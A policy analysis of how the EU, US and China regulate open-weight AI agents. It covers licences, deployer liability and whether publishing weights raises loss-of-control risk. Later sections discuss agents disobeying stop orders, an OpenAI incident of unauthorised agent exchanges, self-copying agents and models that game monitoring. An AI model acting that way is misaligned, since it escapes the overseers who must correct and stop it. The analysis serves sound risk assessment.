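Suppose the insurer is based in the European Union. It downloads gpt-oss-120b, fine-tunes it for a week on its own code and uses it as a coding agent. While fixing a bug, the agent breaks a rule that checks dates. A programmer approves the change without reading it closely, and over the next month the claims software rejects 2,000 valid claims.

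The customers' policies oblige the insurer to pay, whoever or whatever wrote the software. The insurer has little chance of recovering the money from OpenAI, because it bought nothing from the company and the Apache 2.0 licence that comes with the weights disclaims warranties and most liability. It is less clear whether anyone had a legal duty to supervise the agent before it did any damage.

### What the EU asks of the developer

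The EU's AI Act calls the developer of a model its provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and inform companies that build on the model, but the Act waives these two duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or sets extra conditions for users above a certain size. GLM-5.3's licence might not qualify because of its security review for very large hosts.

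A provider also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the provider must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. The model in the example, gpt-oss-120b, probably falls below the threshold. According to OpenAI's model card, training it took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed 400 trillion operations a second per processor, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold.

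None of these duties requires a developer to supervise copies on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A developer can report a serious incident only if someone tells it about the incident or it finds out some other way, and the insurer has no particular reason to tell OpenAI about 2,000 rejected claims.

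### When fine-tuning makes the insurer a provider

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or ten years on a server with eight processors. The insurer's week of fine-tuning on such a server takes 1,344 processor-hours, or 0.06% of the original training, so OpenAI remains the model's only provider. Even above the threshold, the insurer's duties would cover only its own changes.

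The test is easy to apply, but it misses the modifications that matter most for control. Removing a model's safety training takes very little computing power, so nearly all of the thousands of "uncensored" derivatives on Hugging Face would fall far below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could argue that a derivative without refusals carries a significantly different systemic risk. It would still have to identify the maker, who may have used an anonymous account.

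The Act treats an AI system, such as a finished agent, separately from the model inside it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both its provider and its deployer. The insurer built its agent by combining a downloaded model with its own scaffold, so it must meet the provider's duties itself, whereas a customer who buys a finished agent can leave them to the seller. How much this matters depends on what the agent is for.

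### Human oversight and logs

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit assessment, and setting prices for life and health insurance. Using an agent to repair claims software is probably not high-risk, even though a bad repair can affect thousands of people. If the insurer let the same model set health insurance premiums, that use would be high-risk.

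The provider of a high-risk system must build it to record relevant events automatically and to let people oversee and stop it. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also expects these people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as the programmer did when approving the faulty repair.

The deployer must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A company that runs downloaded weights controls all its logs, so this duty covers more of its records than it would for a customer of a closed model. But the Act does not expressly require the deployer to save the model's written reasoning or store the log where the agent cannot alter it. A log that meets the legal minimum could therefore be much less useful in an investigation than the run log described earlier. Six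 months may also be too short if someone discovers a fault only at the end of the year.

An amending regulation has delayed the duties for high-risk uses. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency rules kept their original date.

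| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Provider of any general-purpose model, open or closed | Applies |
| Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | The same providers, except those with exempt open models | Applies |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Applies |
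| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider of the system, such as the online shop that built its own customer-service agent | Applies |
| Logging and means of human oversight built into a high-risk system | Provider of the system | From December 2027, or 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Human oversight and keeping logs in high-risk uses | Deployer | From December 2027, or 2028 for AI in regulated products |

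In the meantime, the insurer still has legal duties under other laws. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers and banks since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess and approve every change to their computer systems. A regulator investigating the rejected claims could ask for those records whether a person or an agent had written the change. The online shop has no such duty because it is not a financial company.

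### What the Commission can do about downloaded copies

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

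The Act defines the recall of an AI system as its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in June, but no developer can disable a copy in the insurer's server room. The Commission could still make the developer take down the files, correct the model and publish a warning, which honest companies would probably follow. A fine could also discourage the developer from releasing its next model carelessly, if it does enough business in Europe to fear one.

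National authorities, rather than the Commission, would ordinarily oversee the insurer's agent, and they could order the insurer to stop using it. The July amendments expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but mainly for systems whose maker also made the underlying model.

The Commission's resources are limited too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. In the Commission's first case, its AI Office is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The case concerns closed models, so it will not settle how the Commission's powers work for open weights. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026),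 the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

### The American review and the case for including open weights

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration has published little about how the review works. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that declines could face export controls. He also reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

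MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt open models from safety review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a misconfiguration during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would be odd if publishing the weights freed the newer model from checks that the older one had to pass.

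Review before release arguably matters more for open weights than for closed models, because nobody can correct every copy if a problem is found later. Some opponents say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, but reviewers can test the altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models. That reply is weaker, because the developer of a closed model can at least inspect fine-tuning data and close accounts.

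The second objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy answers that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. His answer is partly right for the largest models, but much less so for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and he wants the US government to seek cooperation with China.

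Even a mandatory review would not have prevented the insurer's accident, because it would have covered the model and not the deployment. No federal statute specifies how an American company must supervise an open-weight agent it deploys. If the agent harmed people outside the company, a court would ask whether the company had been negligent, and the lack of a monitor or log would be part of the evidence.

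### China's framework and its open releases

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework calls for separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It lists removable safeguards and the lack of central updates as weaknesses of open models, but also notes that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed ones.

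According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants open-source developers and communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the website of China's national radio, adds that companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement.

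The framework is guidance, not law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies. China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models, but they focus on matters such as content control. They also exempt companies that don't offer a service to the public, so they wouldn't cover a Shanghai insurer that used an agent only on its own code.

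The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights but has allowed the release of the leading open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons could change their minds. They may also expect new dangers to appear first in the more advanced American models, leaving them time to react. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 eleven days after his article. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed for a while, but Webster attributes this mainly to business reasons.

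### Licence terms and how they fade

A developer can also try to regulate deployers itself, through the licence, but the most common open-source licences are not suited to this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss, leaves no legal room for limits on use. The licence grants broad rights unconditionally, and its full list of conditions for passing the software on does not include following a use policy. About 18% of the models in the study had custom licences that limited use, and Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate use policy.

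*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models of the same name, describes Apache-licensed weights behind a download page that records each user's agreement to a use policy. The developers don't say whether this is legally sufficient. The record could at least help them contact users after a fault, but people who get the weights from someone else never see the page.

Terms also get lost when people adapt a model and publish the result. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use, through up to ten rounds of adaptation. The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 rounds, which implies that only about a fifth show them after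 three rounds.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of descendants after one round and 9% after seven. Missing licence information was the main cause. They found no similar collapse among Python software packages, which formally declare the other packages they depend on.

Even fewer restrictions reach finished products. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specifically for AI models are kept only 4.2% of the time when a model is built into an application.

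The restriction still applies when the label disappears. Some licences require every derivative to carry the original limits, so an insurer that chose a derivative four generations from the original might break a term it had never seen. Hugging Face could reduce the problem by requiring every uploader to declare the terms. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this helped even with moderate enforcement. A rule that copied each parent's terms to its derivatives needed nearly complete enforcement, because many family trees start with a model that has no terms to copy.

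Even with complete labels, the developer would still have to find and sue anyone who ignored them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Most restrictions also rule out only certain purposes, and no developer would forbid repairing claims software. A licence could instead require the insurer to keep a monitor and a run log, but the developer could not see whether it did.

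License terms probably work best against companies that host models for others, because these companies advertise their services. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of outside hosts' revenue. If a developer can find hosts and collect money from them, it could also require them to monitor for abuse.

### Should the deployer be liable?

The argument for putting the main duty on deployers is that they have the controls. The insurer chose the agent's permissions, the monitor and the reviewer, and it alone could have held back the faulty repair. It also knows what the agent is for, which OpenAI could not have known when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. If the insurer has to pay for the damage its agent does, it has a reason to spend money on supervision. A rule that made OpenAI pay for every accident with gpt-oss would weaken that reason and might end open releases.

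Liability works only if victims can find the deployer, though. In the earlier illustration, a monitor caught about six harmful actions a year and took 60 hours of a reviewer's time. Suppose that time costs $6,000 and each harmful action would cost other people $5,000. The monitor is then worth having, because it prevents $30,000 of damage. But if victims can trace only one harmful action in ten to the company behind it, the company can expect to save only $3,000 in compensation, so going without the monitor is cheaper for it. Victims of an agent on a rented server may be even less able to trace the deployer, particularly if the deployer is abroad. A small deployer like the online shop may also be unable to pay for a large accident, or to judge whether the model it downloaded was sound.

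Courts could partly correct for this by treating a missing log as evidence against the deployer. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts similarly presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. The directive counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the rejected claims.

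*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on the directive's logic to propose that companies distributing open-weight models commercially should bear a proportionate share of liability for foreseeable harm. Victims could then seek compensation from the distributor when the deployer has disappeared. The proposal would also fit a company that sells a ready-made agent with no monitor and every permission switched on, since the shop's owner relies on those defaults. It fits less well where a skilled deployer has changed the model and replaced the safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for models that people modify for harmful purposes.

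Private contracts can bind some deployers sooner than legislation can. The insurance company in the example probably buys liability cover, and its insurer could require narrow permissions, a tested off switch and a year of run logs before covering damage caused by agents. A hospital group that buys staff health insurance from the company could ask it for the same safeguards. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* already tells university staff to verify a model's publisher and check the file's fingerprint before connecting the model to internal systems. A large customer can write such checks into its contracts with suppliers, including suppliers abroad.

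Insurers would find it difficult to set a fair premium without figures on how often open-weight agents cause damage. An insurer could begin to collect these figures by requiring customers to report how many jobs their agents run and how many go wrong. The figures would leave out criminals and hobbyists, who seldom buy liability insurance for their agents.

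## Does publishing weights make loss of control more likely?

Researchers who study loss of control lack the same figures that the insurers lack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and regaining it is hard. The faulty repair to the claims software doesn't qualify, because the programmers could stop the agent and correct the code once they noticed the fault.

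Publishing weights could make an agent more likely to get out of control, or make such an episode last longer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification that separates severity from persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A severe episode that is easy to interrupt is "bounded" loss of control, while one that is both severe and persistent is "strict".

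Publishing weights clearly makes it easier for a loss of control to persist, because nobody can shut down every copy of a public model. The effect of publication on how often loss of control starts is much harder to establish.

### Is loss of control mainly a problem for laboratories?

Many control researchers have worried less about open models than about the laboratories, where the most capable models appear first. On this view, a company would see dangerous behaviour in its own model months before any public model was capable of it. The company would warn everyone else, and developers or governments would stop the release of similar weights.

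Since 2025, critics of this view have argued that loss of control in open models is at least as serious as in laboratories and harder to prevent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Open-weight agents will soon be able to cause severe harm if nobody controls them.
2. Among the many people who run them, some will take no precautions.
3. Nobody can add precautions to those people's copies or recall the weights.
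4. No government has a workable way to stop publication in time.

The premise about precautions is well supported. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early agent, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It failed, but the attempt showed that somebody will try almost anything an agent makes possible. The exposed servers that SentinelLABS counted suggest that carelessness is far more common than deliberate misuse.

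The premise about governments is also plausible. A ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer, and the weights might leak anyway, as an early Llama model's did in 2023 after Meta shared them with selected researchers. Enforcing a ban on possession could require intrusive surveillance of private computers. The critics are therefore mostly arguing that a ban would be difficult, and they don't necessarily want one.

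The events of 2026 partly tested the warning system that the laboratory view relies on. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' behaviour, which counts against the fear that companies would keep such things quiet. But it missed warnings for weeks, and its account came after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The account did not lead to a general pause. Other developers, including Z.AI in August and Moonshot in November, went on publishing weights, and no government stopped them. They may have been right to continue, since the incident involved more capable models with some safeguards switched off.

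### Replies to the critics

Some people who design control protocols reply that they work on techniques for developers who want to keep control, since nobody else would use them. Choosing to work on this does not mean they believe all developers will be careful. Careless operators are a different problem, which calls for safe default settings, laws and defences for the people who might be harmed.

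This answers the complaint about the research but doesn't solve the problem of careless operators. The two problems also overlap, because a monitor designed for a careful developer can become a default in a scaffold that careless operators download.

Another reply is that the world is safer if the most powerful developers control their models, even if weaker models run without safeguards. The controlled models can find security flaws, detect attacks and compete for resources with any agent that escapes. Some forecasters go further and expect that by the time open models become dangerous, closed models will be far enough ahead for their owners to neutralise the threat. Doing so might require worldwide surveillance of people who run models, and it would give great power to whoever carried it out.

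Defenders also have the advantage of more computing power. A runaway agent could copy its weights freely but not the processors needed to run them, so with a few stolen machines it would face companies with very large data centres. This is a good argument against the fear that such an agent would out-earn or out-research everyone else, but a weak one against the fear of harms that need little computation, such as explaining how to make a weapon.

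These replies give reason to think that open models are less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that defenders stay ahead and use their lead. They don't rule out smaller harms. A large company's well-controlled model will not stop an abandoned agent from emptying a stranger's account unless someone is using that model to protect the account.

### Why one framework leaves the risk out

Concordia AI and Z.AI take the opposite position in the framework they published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

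The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics ask whether the danger is greater in open models or in laboratories, while Tse and colleagues ask whether publishing a model's weights adds to the danger compared with releasing it through a hosted service. Loss of control in open models could be very serious even if hosted release of the same models would have been just as bad.

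The framework is not entirely consistent in leaving out loss of control. It adopts "red lines" from an earlier framework, including one for loss of control, and a developer is supposed to suspend the release of a model that crosses any of them. The developer would therefore have to test for loss of control without guidance on how publication changes the risk. Two of the accident risks the framework covers, weakened safety training and inherited flaws such as an ability to game monitoring, could also contribute to loss of control. Z.AI publishes weights itself, which gives it an interest in the narrower scope.

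#### How much does missing evidence count?

How much a lack of evidence should change someone's estimate depends on how likely the evidence was to surface. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that open release makes loss of control much more common. If a real effect would have had an 80% chance of producing good public evidence by now, finding none should lower their estimate to about 17%. If that chance was 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

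The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for small and medium-sized incidents, because nobody collects the logs of open-weight agents and scans of exposed servers don't reveal what agents do. It fits large incidents less well, because if an agent had spread across thousands of company machines and kept control of them for months, some of the owners would probably have noticed. The lack of evidence is therefore a fair reason to doubt that open-weight agents are already causing large, lasting incidents, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often agents disobey their deployers for a few hours.

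A broader review by Uuk and colleagues in October 2026 was similarly cautious, judging loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The review assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory.

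No study did well at showing that its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to test this responsibly, since nobody should release a self-copying agent on the internet to see how far it spreads. Uuk and colleagues also warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or trace after deployment. They conclude that weak evidence calls for better tests and is no reason to dismiss the risk. They also ask regulators not to divert resources from better-documented risks.

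The review is a limited guide to open weights. None of its eight properties concerns how a developer releases a model. It rates replication "speculative" because two studies disagreed, but it covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the release of those that did best in Palisade's copying experiments. It also defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as a failure to predict or steer the system reliably. That definition fits downloaded weights poorly, because the insurer can steer its coding agent even though OpenAI cannot.

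Directly comparing hosted and downloaded copies of the same model would help more than another general review. Several developers both host a model and publish its weights. One of them could count how often agents on its own service ignore an order to stop, per million runs, and ask outside deployers to volunteer the same figure for downloaded copies. The volunteers would probably be more careful than the average deployer, so the comparison would understate any difference. But if even their failure rate were several times higher, Tse and colleagues would have the kind of evidence they are waiting for.

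### How far behind are open models?

The laboratory view depends on a lead that lasts long enough to be useful. Estimates of that lead vary with the abilities measured and the models compared.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model is behind by finding the first publicly available closed model that had reached its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its own estimates on its page *Open-weight models*.

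For loss of control, a model's general score matters less than skills such as breaking into other machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 separate hacking tasks. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the network comparison weaker because it had fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

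In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3. The institute's newest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), come from harder networks with stronger security. To stay out of control, an agent would also have to work for a long time without help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring this by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

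| What the estimate measures | Source | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, best open model | Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Separate hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | AISI | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
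| Index of hacking ability | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Harder simulated networks | AISI | December 2026 | About 5 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |

The last figure may change. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and short trends often change. The institute, by contrast, found in December that the gap in hacking ability had stayed roughly the same since July.

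All of these estimates measure time from the public release of a closed model. Laboratories may have had the same ability in private for some time before that, so their lead may be longer than the table shows. The institute also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

A public model's abilities can also grow after release. In early 2025, researchers found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an ordinary model to reason at length. People could apply this method to weights that were already public. A lag measured on release day therefore doesn't show what the same weights could do a year later.

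#### What the delay buys

The delay has already helped with security flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave its partners four to five months to look for flaws before Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similarly good at building complete attacks.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders with a head start of several months can lose some of it if their updates are slow.

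The lag is less useful for writing new rules. The EU's postponement of duties for many high-risk systems alone lasted 16 months, about four times the typical lag. Four months is enough for a company to change its monitors or for a scaffold's developer to tighten the default permissions. It is also enough to warn deployers about a kind of misbehaviour that has appeared in closed models, if the company that saw it reports it promptly. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to connect the first signs of trouble with a serious incident, which would use up almost half of a four-month lag.

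A restriction on one model can soon lose its effect if the weights of a comparable model are published. Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, were withdrawn in June. Five months after Mythos 5 first appeared, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably in the institute's simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

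Publishing weights also helps people who want to prevent loss of control. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Researchers can attach probes to such a model, alter it, and repeat one another's experiments. The UK AI Security Institute says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* is mostly about the dangers, but in it he calls this kind of research hard to overvalue.

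Many of the experiments needed to assess loss of control used open weights, including the one with the worm that ran on captured machines. A company that wanted to hide a weakness in its model could not have stopped these experiments. By contrast, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had six days and worked under terms set by the company.

But they had a record of what more than a thousand agents did in a real incident, which weights alone don't provide. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can study how it might behave, but can't see how other people's copies have behaved. Open weights are therefore better for studying why things go wrong, while a developer's central logs are better for measuring how often they do.

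A developer could give its weights to vetted researchers instead of publishing them. This would preserve much of the benefit, particularly for well-known institutes. But the developer would choose the researchers, and could leave out its critics or people at small universities. Vetted access would also exclude most defenders, such as a company that urgently needs to analyse an attack on its own machines.

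The research also has drawbacks. Attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). And when outsiders discover a flaw in a published model, the discovery protects future models and attentive deployers, but other copies keep the flaw. Whether publication is worthwhile on balance depends on how much of the research could not have been done with an older open model or vetted access. That may be a lot for the first open model at a new level of ability, but the fifth model at the same level probably teaches researchers much less.

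### One large failure or many small ones

If one company hosts every agent, a single mistake can affect all of them. Tse and colleagues list less dependence on any single point of failure as one advantage of open weights. The incident at OpenAI supports their point, since about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchange inside one company with one set of monitors. Separate deployers have different passwords, networks and staff, so a failure at the insurer need not affect anyone else.

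The same separation makes it almost certain that someone will be careless. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, and each organisation that runs agents has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its agents.

| | One company runs all 10,000 | 10,000 deployers run one each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents out of control per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that at least one gets out of control | 2% | Almost 100% |
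| Chance that all of them do | 2% | Almost zero |

The average is the same, so which arrangement is safer depends on what a single runaway agent can do. If it can only damage its deployer's files, many small failures are easier to survive than one enormous one. If it can copy itself to other machines and keep going, a single failure may be enough for loss of control, and spreading agents across thousands of deployers is then more dangerous. Outside test networks, today's agents are closer to the first case, but the copying experiments are a reason to expect this to change.

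The table oversimplifies both cases. A large company can afford better monitors than the online shop, so its chance of failure should be lower. Thousands of deployers may share a base model and a scaffold, along with their flaws, so having many separate operators protects most when they use different models and monitors. Shared safe defaults reduce carelessness but make the operators' failures more alike.

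### Small increases in risk add up

A developer deciding whether to publish could estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If people can already download an equally capable model, another may add very little. The estimate should also account for theft, because withholding the weights keeps them private only while the developer can protect them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

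The choice of which existing model to compare a new one with matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Tse and colleagues write that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal who wants a piece of harmful text can get it from an open or a closed model. But two models with equal abilities can differ greatly in how hard they are to stop. The developer of a closed model can cut off a runaway agent, so publishing the weights of an equally capable model still adds risk. For loss of control, only an existing open-weight model gives a fair comparison.

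Even with a fair comparison, small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious loss-of-control incident is 1 in 1,000, and developers publish any model that raises the current risk by no more than 5%. If a new leading model appears every month and each raises the risk by the full 5%, the yearly risk reaches 1.8 in 1,000 after one year, 3.2 after two and about 10 after four, although every release followed the rule. Nobody can measure these risks so precisely, which makes a slow increase even easier to miss. Better defences could also lower the total risk while the models improve.

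Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend. But their scheme for deciding how much testing a release needs works against this, because it compares an open model with the best closed models of the day and allows lighter measures for releases well below that level. As closed models improve, more capable open models qualify for the lighter measures. A developer that always stayed a year behind could keep using them while publishing models that would have been at the frontier a year earlier.

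A fixed reference point would prevent this. Developers could compare each release with the open models available on a set date, such as 1 January 2026, and agree on how much total risk to accept beyond what those models pose. They would move the date forward only when defences had improved enough to justify it, for example when most scaffolds came with permissions and a monitor switched on. A developer has little reason to adopt such a limit alone, because a competitor's release would use up the allowance anyway.
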